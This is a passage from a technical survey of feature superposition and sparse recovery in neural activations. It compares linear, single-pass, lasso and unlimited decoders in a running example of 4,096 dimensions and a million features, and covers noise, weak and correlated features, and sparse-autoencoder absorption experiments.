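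### Reading almost every pattern takes a width of order k log m

Most patterns are much easier to read than the worst ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes a set of k active features first and then draws the feature directions at random. With no noise, plain inner products read all m features to within ε, with probability at least 1 − p, if

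d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p).

This grows only linearly with k. The active values can be anything between −1 and 1, as long as they do not depend on the directions. With a tolerance of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, the condition allows 26 active features in the running example. Vompa tested a normal approximation of the failure rate against simulations, running 40,000 trials per setting with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. The approximation became accurate as failures became rare. Using it in the running example raises the limit from 26 to about 31.

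A sharp threshold for the single-pass decoder follows from a theorem by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*. They study how wide a layer must be for the next one to compute logical functions of stored features, and reading a single feature is the simplest case. The features have values 0 and 1, and the directions are random. The interference on each reading is then close to normal, with variance k/d. Among the m − k inactive features, the highest reading is about √(2 ln(m − k) · k/d). Among the k active ones, the lowest is about √(2 ln k · k/d) below 1. A cut fits between them if

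d > 2k(√ln(m − k) + √ln k)².

In the running example, this gives a limit of 62 active features with the cut at 0.65, compared with 37 with the cut at 1/2. The cut should be above 1/2 because far more features are inactive than active, and any inactive feature could produce a false reading. Li and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of large k, no rule that sets each probe from its own feature's direction can beat this threshold.

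The transition is gradual at finite size. Normal tails imply that about one input in six still has an error at 62 active features and that the error rate falls to 1% at about 46.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach the same rate without assuming random directions. They assume each feature is active independently with the same probability, and prove that the bias-and-ReLU decoder usually identifies the active features if their expected number is well below d/log m. The dictionary must be nearly tight, meaning that its directions cover the space evenly, and its coherence must be well below 1/log m. In the running example, random directions have a coherence of 0.11, which is so high that the theorem's formula for the allowed activation probability gives a negative number at a 1% failure rate. If the coherence were equal to the Welch bound, the formula would allow 16 active features on average.

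### Why the two rates do not conflict

The two rates differ because interference adds up differently on typical and worst-case inputs. On a typical input, the k contributions to a reading have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √(k/d). On the worst input, they are unusually large and all have the same sign, so the error grows in proportion to k. Keeping the error below a fixed tolerance for all m features therefore requires a width d of order k log m for typical inputs and k² log m for the worst input.

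Inputs that cause large errors are easy to construct. In the running example, the 100 features whose directions overlap most with any chosen feature's have an average overlap with it of about 0.06. Activating all 100 makes the chosen feature read as about 6 when its true value is 0, whereas the typical error is 0.16.

Vompa's formula also explains the extra factor of k. It guarantees a small failure probability p for one set of active features, chosen before the directions. For the same argument to cover all sets at once, p must be smaller than one over the number of sets. The logarithm of the number of sets is about k ln(m/k), and substituting this for ln(1/p) in the formula turns k into k².

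The guarantee for one fixed set is still useful for a network whose directions are already in place. If each set fails for at most 1% of random dictionaries, then a random dictionary fails, on average, on at most 1% of sets. The guarantee does not cover a network whose inputs favour sets of features with strongly overlapping directions.

### More than one pass

Approximate message passing starts with a single pass and gradually approaches sparse optimisation in later rounds. In the running example, those rounds raise the typical-case limit from about 62 to 373.

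Vompa tested this on real activations by adding correction rounds to an SAE that keeps only its 32 largest units. On activations from the image model CLIP, 16 rounds raised the share of variance explained from 0.700 to 0.758. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the share was 0.999 with or without them. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss by 0.100 with no extra rounds and by 0.132 with 16. With a different method, which picks out one feature at a time, the increase was 0.041. Vompa attributes the one-at-a-time method's advantage to a few extremely large values in the language model's activations. Each decoder had its own trained dictionary, so these results do not isolate the decoder's effect. They also measure reconstruction rather than recovery of the true features, which are unknown.

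### The unlimited decoder

Suppose a decoder could check every possible set of active features and return the sparsest one that explains the activations exactly. With random directions, any d columns of the dictionary are linearly independent. Two different vectors of feature values, each with at most k active features, differ in at most 2k entries, so they produce different activations if 2k ≤ d. In the running example, the decoder would therefore recover every vector with up to 2,048 active features.

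For almost all feature values, the limit is higher still. If k is below d, the activations lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by the active directions. The span of any other set of at most k directions overlaps this space only in a lower-dimensional subspace, where values drawn from a continuous distribution fall with probability zero. The sparsest explanation is therefore the true one up to k = d − 1, or 4,095. At k = d, every set of d directions explains the activations equally well.

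These limits assume infinitely precise activations. If feature values were exactly 0 or 1, infinite precision would remove the limit, because with random directions all 2ᵐ patterns would produce different activations. Real activations have finite precision, and Shi and colleagues give the corresponding counting bound: a layer cannot encode more distinct messages than it has states. At 16 bits per number, a layer of width 4,096 holds 65,536 bits. Specifying which 4,095 of a million features are active takes about 38,000 bits, which leaves fewer than 7 bits for each value. The bound does not rule out 4,095 active features, but it leaves little margin for error.

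### All four decoders in the running example

Every figure in this table is for a width of 4,096 and a million features, with known directions and no noise.

| Decoder | Patterns covered | Active features | Further assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map, error below 1/2 | every | 4 | random directions, values from −1 to 1; guaranteed by coherence alone |
| Linear map, error below 1/2 | 99% on average | 26 | random directions, values from −1 to 1; Vompa's sufficient condition |
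| Single pass with bias and ReLU | every | about 6 | random directions, plain inner products, values 0 or 1, best bias for each feature |
| Single pass with bias and ReLU | every | at most 65 | any directions and probes, values 0 or 1 |
| Single pass with bias and ReLU | almost every | 62 | random directions, values 0 or 1, best shared bias; 37 with the cut at 1/2 |
| Sparse optimisation | every | below 153 | random directions, values of either sign |
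| Sparse optimisation | almost every | 373 | random directions, values of either sign; 421 if non-negative |
| Unlimited | every | 2,048 | random directions, infinite precision |
| Unlimited | almost every | 4,095 | random directions, infinite precision, continuous values |

The two figures for linear maps are guarantees, so the true limits are somewhat higher. Requiring a decoder to recover every pattern, rather than almost every pattern, lowers the threshold much more for a single pass than for sparse optimisation. With random directions, the threshold falls by a factor of ten for a single pass and by a factor of at least 2.4 for sparse optimisation.

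### Checking a published comparison

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare linear and nonlinear decoding using an example with m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active. They write that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a typical width of 4,096 is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery. These figures come from k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) respectively, which are the growth rates from the theorems with the unknown constants set to 1.

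The first figure is too low. The sharp formula for basis pursuit gives about 1,310 dimensions, or 1,200 if the features are non-negative. With 920 dimensions, basis pursuit would fail beyond about 67 active features.

No theorem supports the second figure at these numbers, and the true requirement for reading every pattern could be far from 20,000 dimensions. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies only when the tolerance is above √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.2 here, and a decoder that always returns zero already keeps every error to 1 or less. Their version for features with values 0 and 1 uses the same rank theorem, which in that proof needs more than four million features when 100 are active, and here there are only one million. The floor on average interference does apply, and it implies that reading every pattern takes at least 9,700 dimensions. The random construction in their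 upper bound would use more than two million dimensions, although one million would be enough to give every feature its own.

For typical patterns, the formula for a single pass with the best bias gives about 6,900 dimensions. The fair comparison is then between 1,310 and 6,900, a factor of about five instead of the published 22. A width of 4,096 still falls between the two, so the qualitative conclusion of Barin-Pacela and colleagues still holds. The failure is mild, however, since with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions and the cut raised to 0.72, a single pass would miss about four active features per input and report about two inactive ones.

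## Noise, weak features and approximate sparsity

The thresholds so far assume that exactly k features are active and that the activations contain nothing else. Real activations also contain rounding error, very weak features and anything for which the dictionary has no direction. Small amounts of these do not move the threshold for sparse optimisation, but they make k hard to define, every estimate slightly wrong, and the exact set of active features much harder to identify.

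### How much the decoder amplifies noise

Suppose that x = Az + w, where the d entries of w are independent normal noise with variance σ². Basis pursuit is a poor decoder here because it has to explain x exactly. In the running example it would use about 4,096 features, most of them to fit the noise. The usual replacement is the lasso, which minimises

½‖x − Az‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

and so can leave part of x unexplained. A larger penalty λ generally gives a sparser answer.

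Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, calculated the lasso's error at the best λ. Their argument extends the one for approximate message passing, in which a mean squared error of e per feature causes interference of variance e/δ on each reading. Noise adds σ² to this variance, so soft thresholding brings the error down to at most M(ε)(σ² + e/δ), where M(ε) is the denoising error that sets the noiseless threshold. In the worst case the error settles where e equals this expression, which gives

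e = σ² · M(ε) / (1 − M(ε)/δ).

If M(ε) is below δ, the error is at most this finite multiple of the noise variance, whatever the strengths of the active features. The multiple becomes infinite at M(ε) = δ, which is the noiseless threshold. Above that threshold, the error can exceed any given multiple of the noise variance for some choice of feature strengths.

The factor 1/(1 − M(ε)/δ) is also the total variance of noise and interference on each reading, divided by σ². In the running example it stays small until the layer is close to the threshold of 373:

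| Active features, k | Noise and interference on each reading, as a multiple of σ² | Inactive features with a false nonzero value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 2,200 |
| 300 | 5.9 | 3,100 |
| 360 | 34 | 3,600 |

These are worst-case figures for the penalty that minimises the worst-case error. The formula began as a heuristic that agreed with simulations, and later work proved the underlying error analysis for Gaussian dictionaries. Guarantees based on restricted isometry also cover noise but, as Donoho and colleagues point out, only in a small part of the region below the threshold.

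*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes the same kind of threshold for the best possible decoder, so the divergence is not limited to the lasso. With enough dimensions, that decoder's error stays within a fixed multiple of the noise variance, but with too few, the multiple grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

### Identifying exactly the active features

The false values in the last column of the table arise because the lasso in effect sets a reading to zero only if it is within τ standard deviations of zero. With 100 active features, the best τ is 3.24, and about one inactive feature in 800 has a reading outside that range by chance. In a layer with a million features, that gives 1,200 false features against 100 active ones. Most of the false values are small, so they add little to the squared error. Reducing the noise makes them smaller but not fewer, because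 the best penalty shrinks along with the noise.

Support recovery, which means identifying exactly which features are active, therefore has a stricter limit. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved that with random directions the lasso's nonzero values match the active features, with the right signs, if

d > 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1,

and that they fail to match if d is smaller. Both statements hold with a probability that tends to 1 as the problem grows. In the running example the limit is 143 active features, compared with 373 for exact recovery without noise.

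The extra requirement comes from the penalty. The lasso shrinks every active value by roughly λ, which leaves a remnant of each active direction in the unexplained part of x. These remnants overlap with a typical inactive direction by about λ√(k/(d − k)). The largest of the m − k overlaps is about √(2 ln(m − k)) times that, and if it exceeds λ, the lasso gives the corresponding feature a false value. Since λ appears on both sides of this comparison, it cancels and leaves Wainwright's condition, so no choice of penalty can avoid the limit.

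The formula for M(ε), in which each active feature requires 1 + τ² dimensions, gives almost the same answer. To keep false readings out of a million features, τ² has to rise to about 2 ln(m − k), or 27.6. Each active feature then requires 28.6 dimensions, so 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 143 active features.

Wainwright's guarantee also requires the active features to be strong enough. In the scaling used here, λ must be large compared with σ√ln(m − k) so that noise doesn't make inactive features appear active. The smallest active value must in turn be large compared with λ so that the penalty doesn't set active features to zero.

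If δ and the fraction of active features stay fixed while the layer grows, the lasso eventually fails to recover the exact support at any nonzero fraction. For recovery to keep succeeding at a fixed δ, the number of active features can grow only in proportion to m/ln m. Wainwright checked the threshold in simulations with 128, 256 and 512 features and 200 trials per point. The success rate rose steeply near the predicted value, and more steeply for larger problems.

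The limit of 143 applies when every nonzero lasso value is counted as an active feature. A second cut-off that discards small values can raise this limit if the active features are strong. Under the formulas of Donoho and colleagues, each reading behaves like the true value plus normal noise with the variance in the table. A second cut-off on those readings could separate active from inactive features if every active value is above about 10σ with 100 active features, or about 21σ with 300.

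### Weak features disappear first

Features in a real layer probably differ in strength. With 100 active features, the lasso's cut-off is at most 3.9σ. The lasso finds a feature about 5% of the time if its strength is half the cut-off, about 50% of the time if it equals the cut-off, and about 95% of the time if it is 1.5 times the cut-off. It also subtracts the cut-off from every value it keeps, so even very strong features have a typical error of about 4σ.

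Raising the cut-off removes false features but loses more real ones. To make even one false feature unlikely, τ has to rise from 3.24 to about 5.3. The heavier shrinkage also increases the interference, so the cut-off can reach 9.6σ. The lasso then misses most features between 3.9σ and 9.6σ, most of which it would otherwise have found. Usually no setting keeps all the real features and removes all the false ones, so recovery is normally partial. The decoder finds strong features reliably, middling ones on some inputs and weak ones hardly ever.

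A single-pass decoder has the same problem. Vompa notes that the variances of noise and interference add. For active values of 1, the variance of a reading is k/d + σ². Noise with a tenth of the signal's total squared size therefore acts like 10% more active features, which lowers the single-pass limit in the running example from 62 to about 57. The decoder can separate active features from inactive ones only if the smallest active value exceeds the largest error on an inactive feature plus the largest error on an active one.

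Unequal feature strengths also help decoders that pick out one feature at a time, as in Vompa's test on Qwen3-4B, because these decoders can subtract the large values before looking for the small ones. The values decayed more strongly in Qwen3-4B than in CLIP, but they came from trained SAEs, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's own features.

### A long tail of weak features

So far we have assumed that k is a definite number. *Compressed Sensing over ℓp-balls* (Donoho, Johnstone and colleagues, 2011) calls that assumption "highly idealized" because it leaves out vectors with a few large entries among many small ones. Such vectors are approximately sparse. *Compressive Sensing over the Grassmann Manifold* (Xu and Hassibi, 2010) defines them as having k large entries, with the absolute values of the other entries summing to less than some number Δ.

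They prove that the error of basis pursuit, measured as a sum of absolute values, is at most

2(C + 1)Δ/(C − 1)

for every such vector. The number C is greater than 1 and measures how far the layer is below the worst-case threshold. At C = 2 the bound is 6Δ, and at C = 3 it is 4Δ. A higher C gives a better bound but allows fewer large entries. As C approaches 1, the allowed k approaches the worst-case threshold for exactly sparse vectors and the bound becomes infinite.

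This guarantee is useful if the tail is short. Suppose instead that the strongest of the million features in the running example has value 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The absolute values of all the features sum to about 14.4, and those after the hundredth sum to Δ = 9.2. Even the best possible bound, 2Δ, is 18.4, which is larger than the error of about 14.4 from guessing that every feature is zero.

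The tail interferes far less with recovery when the dictionary is a typical random one, because its contributions point in many directions and mostly cancel. The squares of the values after the hundredth sum to 0.01. Spread over 4,096 dimensions, these 999,900 features look like noise with a standard deviation of 0.0016, while the hundredth feature has a value of 0.01.

The number of active features in this example depends on the cut-off. Ten features have a value of at least 0.1, 100 have at least 0.01, 1,000 have at least 0.001, and all one million are nonzero. Only the first two counts are below the threshold of 373, although the activations are the same in every case. A claim that a layer is within the recoverable range therefore means little without the cut-off used to count active features.

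A better question is how strong a feature must be for a decoder to find it. The error formulas hold for any distribution of values, so they apply to the power law. At the best penalty, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.0016, and the layer has no other noise. The cut-off is 3.06 times that, or about 0.005, so the lasso finds roughly the 200 strongest features. The total squared error is about 0.011, compared with 1.64 for the sum of all the squared values. The decoder therefore accounts for more than 99% of the squared feature strength, although it misses nearly all of the features.

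Donoho and colleagues summarise their general result by saying that undersampling has the same effect as adding noise to complete observations. They consider vectors whose absolute values, raised to some power p between 0 and 1, sum to at most 1. If features far outnumber dimensions, the worst-case total squared error of the best lasso is about

(2 ln(m/d)/d)^(2/p − 1).

The fraction in brackets is 1/373 in the running example, the reciprocal of the noiseless threshold. *Minimum Complexity Pursuit for Universal Compressed Sensing* (2012) shows that keeping only the k largest entries of such a vector gives a squared error of at most (1/k)^(2/p − 1). The two expressions agree at k = 373. So the threshold still applies to approximately sparse features, though less sharply. In the worst case, the lasso's error is about as large as the bound on the error from knowing all the feature values and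 keeping the largest 373.

Real sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have many units close to the cut-off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring units, for example 16 out of 32,768 for the small language model Pythia-70M. In five public pairs of SAEs, setting one active unit to zero changed which units were active in the SAE one layer later in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the unit's value by only 10% did so in 19% to 25% of cases.

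When the active set changed, units that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in unit values, because a unit that just passes the cut-off jumps from zero to a large value. In a pair of SAEs with ordinary ReLU units, whose values rise smoothly from zero, the share was 5%. A small change in the activations can therefore greatly change the list of active units, even if the underlying feature values have barely moved.

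### Dense features

A few dense features, meaning features active on most inputs, do little harm if they are identified in advance. The lasso can then exempt them from the penalty, which is equivalent to first removing their directions from the activations, so each removes only one dimension. In the running example, fifty dense features would lower the threshold for the others from 373 to about 368. If the decoder penalises them like any other feature, they count as 50 of the 373 active features allowed on every input.

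A standard SAE has no such exemption, so its penalty applies to a dense unit on nearly every token. This pushes training toward suppressing the unit or splitting its contribution among narrower ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related effect called absorption, in which a unit for the word "short" can displace a broader one for words that start with "s".

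Their own theory concerns a property spread thinly over many directions. They model the activations on reasoning text as the sum of a cue and a random component. The cue, such as the recurring word "wait", has strength a along a single direction. The random component stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning, and has typical total size b, spread evenly over r further directions. All the directions are perpendicular and the decoder knows them, so without a sparsity penalty it could recover everything.

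With a penalty, the decoder soft-thresholds every entry by a fixed amount t. The cue loses t once. The spread-out component loses up to t in each of its r directions, where the typical value is only b/√r. With u = t√r/b, the expected squared size of what survives is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2)/u.

If a = b = 1, r = 1,000 and t = 0.1, the cue keeps 81% of its squared size, while the spread-out component, which started equally large, keeps less than 0.2%.

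An SAE that keeps only its K largest entries discards less, but the result is similar. Ma and colleagues prove that, in expectation, at most a share (K/r)(2 ln(2r) + 2) of the spread-out component survives. For K = 32 and r = 1,000, this bound is 55%, and a direct calculation puts the share at about 20%. For r = 10,000, the bound is 7%. With K fixed, the share approaches zero as r grows. All the directions are perpendicular, so interference does not contribute to this loss.

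Ma and colleagues then tested whether individual SAE units track reasoning, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset drawn from six open-weight models. For each combination, they picked the 100 units whose activity differed most between worked reasoning and ordinary web text. For each unit, they took a few of the words that activated it most strongly and inserted them into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the units responded, including those with small effects. In the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 of the 100 units showed a large effect, meaning a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

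They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to help examine 248 of the units that did not respond. For each unit, the model had up to ten rounds to write non-reasoning text that activated the unit and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the unit barely activated. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning unit. In a small additional test on Gemma-3-12B, amplifying any of the three top-ranked units did not improve accuracy on either of two reasoning benchmarks and usually reduced it.

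These results would be expected if sparsity keeps the cue and discards the rest, but they do not show that this is the cause. The experiments did not measure how much of a spread-out component the SAEs lost, and the units might have followed particular words for other reasons. The definition of a genuine unit was also strict, so a unit that responded partly to reasoning and partly to wording would not have met it. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be distributed over many units, in which case testing one unit at a time would miss it.

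## Correlated features and directions that are not random

The thresholds so far assume that feature directions are random and that the set of active features is independent of them. A trained layer probably breaks both assumptions, because the same data determines which features occur together and which directions they get. Randomness is a mild assumption, but independence matters much more, and violating it can raise or lower a threshold.

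### Other matrices, same curve

Donoho and Tanner ran simulations with eight kinds of non-Gaussian matrix, including matrices of random zeros and ones, matrices with mostly zero entries, and random selections of rows from Fourier and Hadamard matrices. The phase transitions all looked the same as the Gaussian one. Statistical testing still detected differences in success rates, but these shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m, which suggests that the success rates approach a shared limit as problems get larger.

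Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari (2012) proved in *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* that the limit is the same for any matrix of independent entries with mean zero and equal variance, if very large entries are rare enough and every entry includes some Gaussian noise, however little. They think the noise condition is an artefact of their proof.

Some matrices are exceptions. If every entry of the matrix is 1, all feature directions are identical and no decoder can separate them. Very sparse matrices did worse than Gaussian ones at small sizes because some of their columns were linearly dependent by chance. Some specially constructed matrices do better than random ones when values are non-negative. Donoho and Tanner noted that all the matrices they tested had an "air of 'orthogonality'", and they always picked the active entries at random. Their experiments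 therefore don't cover features with similar directions that tend to occur together.

Without noise, correlations between neurons don't affect whether features can be recovered. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix can make neurons strongly correlated, but it leaves the solutions of Az = x unchanged, so basis pursuit returns the same answer. Takeda and Kabashima (2010), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Compressed Sensing Utilizing Correlated Compression Matrix*, used the replica method and also found that only correlations between feature directions affect the threshold.

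### Two features at cosine 0.9

Take two feature directions of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.9, 0.436).

If both features have value 1, the activations are (1.9, 0.436). If feature 1 has value 2 and feature 2 is off, they are (2, 0). These two points are 0.45 apart, compared with 1.41 if the directions were perpendicular. Noise of length 0.1 along a₁ − a₂ changes the estimated values from (1, 1) to (1.22, 0.78).

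More generally, suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every dimension and the decoder fits the two values by least squares. The error in their sum then has standard deviation 1.03σ, and the error in their difference 4.5σ. Both would be 1.41σ for perpendicular directions. At a cosine of 0.99, the error in the difference rises to 14σ. The decoder can recover the combined strength of the two features, but not how it divides between them. Greater sparsity can't help, because in this example no other features are active and the decoder is already given which two are.

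*Sparse Signal Processing with Linear and Nonlinear Observations* (2013) gives a similar result for a whole dictionary. If all the directions share a component that gives every pair a correlation r, the problem is equivalent to one with uncorrelated directions and the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by 1 − r. At r = 0.9, the ratio falls tenfold, just as the variance of the difference grows tenfold in the two-feature example.

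Without noise, correlations between directions can raise the number of dimensions needed only slightly. With half of all features active, basis pursuit needs 0.8312 dimensions per feature if directions are uncorrelated. Takeda and Kabashima calculated that this rises to 0.8406 if each direction has a correlation of 0.5 with two neighbours. In *A study of the universal threshold in the L1 recovery* (2012), they instead gave each direction a correlation of 0.9 with one other and got 0.8365. Simulations with 20 to 110 features, extrapolated to infinite size, gave 0.8370.

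Those features were active independently and had random signs, and averaging over the signs hides how much they matter. The threshold can be calculated separately for same and opposite signs using the statistical dimension, as Amelunxen and colleagues do to locate the threshold. Suppose that every direction in the running example has a partner at cosine 0.9, and that partners are always active together. The threshold then rises from 373 active features to about 650 if partners have the same sign, and falls to about 40 if they have opposite signs.

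The vector a₁ − a₂ has length 0.45, but its coefficients have an ℓ1 norm of 2, so other combinations of directions can easily produce it with a smaller norm. The coefficients of a₁ + a₂ have the same ℓ1 norm, but the vector has length 1.95, so it is hard to produce with a smaller norm. For non-negative features that occur together, similar directions therefore make exact recovery easier in a noiseless layer, but they also make the individual values much more sensitive to noise.

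### Fewer possible patterns

Correlated activity can also help a decoder by ruling out most patterns. If only P patterns can occur, each with k active features, a theorem by Blumensath and Davies shows that a random dictionary roughly preserves the length of every allowed vector once the width d is of order k + ln P. When any k of the m features can be active together, this gives the usual rate of k log(m/k), and a smaller P lowers it. In *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008), Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues built on this theorem by adapting two standard recovery algorithms to search only the allowed patterns, and proved that they work at the reduced width.

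Suppose the million features in the running example form 100,000 known groups of ten, and the features in each group are always active together. The 100 active features then make up ten groups. The number of possible patterns falls from about 10⁴⁴² to 10⁴³, and its natural logarithm falls from 1,018 to 100. By the corresponding calculation, the required width falls from 1,310 dimensions for basis pursuit to about 400 for a decoder that penalises the overall size of each group instead of each value separately.

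Features can also form a tree, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "dog" might require "animal". In a binary tree, fewer than 4ᵏ sets of k features satisfy this rule, however large the tree is. The required width is therefore of order k and no longer includes the logarithm of m.

These savings require a decoder built for the specific groups or tree. Small departures from the assumed structure have little effect on recovery, but arbitrary inputs again require a width of order k log(m/k). A standard SAE compares each unit with its own threshold, so it can't apply a rule such as "all ten or none".

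### Interference that helps

Training can instead build co-occurrence into the feature directions. Suppose two features always have equal values and share the same direction vector, of length 1/√2. When both have value 1, each feature's reading gets 1/2 from the feature itself and 1/2 from interference by the other, so both readings are correctly 1.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this constructive interference. In a linear autoencoder that uses the same directions for writing and reading, if the feature values vary in at most d independent ways, the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)zᵢ. Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about m, whereas here they add up to only d. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore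 favours constructive interference.

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and co-authors trained ReLU autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. Seasonal words lined up with their months, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage contained all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the month features, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

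The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members show the drawback of this arrangement. The autoencoder explained more than half of their variance in real passages, but almost none when it received one of the words alone. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation passages that contained it. Much of the apparent recovery is therefore inference from related words. The ReLU and a negative bias suppress false positives when similar words appear without "Beatles". However, the autoencoder could easily miss the band's name among unrelated words, so a good average score does not show that a feature is recoverable in unusual contexts.

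### Errors on unusual combinations

If overlap helps with familiar combinations and hurts with others, it might predict where a model fails. Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026). They estimated directions for each concept from inputs that contained it without the others, so they never ran the model on the combination. For each direction, they added up the absolute values of its cosines with the other directions and divided by the total number of directions. They used the largest result as the combination's interference score.

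They first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", showing each model between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Among models that were neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, accuracy was lower on commands with higher scores, and the ranking by score beat a random order in every model.

They then gave language models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those whose steps the model could answer separately. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell as the interference score rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across bins of questions. Two larger models showed similarly strong relationships. The score also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. For this test, it measured the overlap between the English version of the fact and directions typical of the other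 language. It did better than the baseline for every language and model except Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model can store facts directly in Chinese.

A correlation across bins averages out the differences between individual questions, so −0.855 overstates how well the score predicts a single answer. The language-model vectors were also whole activations, or the main directions of many activations, rather than single feature directions. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues did not test whether changing the overlap in a language model changes the errors. Similar concepts may be easy to confuse for reasons other than interference. Overlap is useful for choosing difficult test cases, but the evidence that it causes the errors is weaker.

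### When one unit is cheaper than several

An SAE can also lose related features even when the activations fully determine them. It could represent "apple", "banana" and "pear" with three units, or with a single "fruit" unit. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when the single unit gives a lower training loss.

Let v be a parent direction of length 1, and give each child feature the direction v + αrᵢ. The vectors rᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to v and to one another, so α measures how much the children differ. If k children of one family are active, each with value 1, the activations are

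x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k).

The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus a price λ for every active unit. Using one unit per child gives no error and costs λk. Using only the parent, with value k, leaves out the αrᵢ terms. They are perpendicular, so the squared error is α²k and the total cost is α²k + λ. The parent is at least as cheap if α²k + λ ≤ λk, or

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

For α² = 1/9, two child directions have a cosine of 0.9, as in the earlier example. The boundary is then 0.22 for two active children and 0.12 for ten, and it approaches α² as k grows. Zhang and colleagues call the switch to the parent "absorption". Other researchers often use that word for a specific unit displacing a general one, as with Ma and colleagues' "short" unit.

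This limit comes from the objective, not from a lack of information in the layer. The inner product of x with rᵢ is α if child i is active and 0 otherwise, so a decoder that knows the directions can tell which children are active. The boundary exists even if the layer has a separate dimension for each feature. Adding width does not move it, but lowering λ restores the children. The activations themselves become ambiguous only if noise is comparable to α.

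Zhang and colleagues checked the formula in 30 synthetic settings, each with 64 dimensions and 20,000 samples. The penalty at which the parent was the better choice on half of the samples differed from the prediction by at most 5.3%. However, this check directly compared the same two strategies as the formula, so it mainly confirms that the formula can use the most common number of active children even though the number varies between samples. They also trained SAEs with a fixed number of active units, and the switch came within one unit of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16, the SAEs kept a parent unit alongside units for individual children.

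Evidence from a real language model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested public SAEs for Pythia-160m on families of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Before the main test, they committed to measuring how often the words in a family shared the same most active unit. They required this measure to have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated boundary, but found +0.41. Family size distorted the measure, because one unit is more likely to be the most active for most words in a small family by chance.

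They then developed another measure, the gap between how closely the SAE's output directions match the parent and how closely they match the children on average. Its correlation with the estimated boundary, controlling for family size, was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. On new families, with the procedure fixed in advance, the correlations were −0.605 and −0.914, and none of 500 random regroupings of the words did as well.

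The new families make it unlikely that the result is due to chance, but the test matches the theory only loosely. The formula requires the number of children active at once, but the estimate uses the size of the family instead. These SAEs also fix the number of active units rather than using a penalty λ, and the two layers needed different definitions of the parent direction. The results support a relationship between family structure and SAE directions, but not the numerical boundary.

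### Features that are not single directions

All of these calculations treat a feature as one number along one direction. The circle of months is hard to describe this way, since it could be twelve features or two coordinates that locate a point in the year. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes these possibilities by whether the features occur together. Neighbouring months occur together, which can explain why the months form a circle. Networks that learn modular addition also arrange numbers in a circle, but their training data contains no such correlations. These networks represent the sine and cosine of an angle because they use them in the calculation.

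A second experiment used the 1,000 largest US cities. A small network learned to predict the direction from one city to another, and each pair appeared only once, so no cities were correlated. A linear probe nevertheless predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when Prieto and co-authors kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. Counting one feature per city would give m = 1,000, even though the network relies mainly on two coordinates.

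Even for a known circle, the number of features depends on the decoder. Two perpendicular directions describe every point if values can be negative. Three directions at 120 degrees are enough if values are non-negative and two can be active at once. If only one unit can be active, no finite number of directions represents every point exactly. Twelve evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 26% of the circle's radius, and reducing the error to 1% takes 315 directions. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so slight noise can change which unit is active. An SAE with more units could keep finding new "features" on the same circle.

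If the decoder knows which planes contain the circles, the theory of groups still applies, with each plane's two coordinates forming a group. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) warns that treating features with a shared geometry as independent directions loses information. A curve that bends through many dimensions is harder still, because a single changing quantity can require many coordinates. The thresholds are less sensitive to uncertainty in m than in k, and one such quantity may count toward k as one active feature or as dozens.

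## When the feature directions must be learned from data

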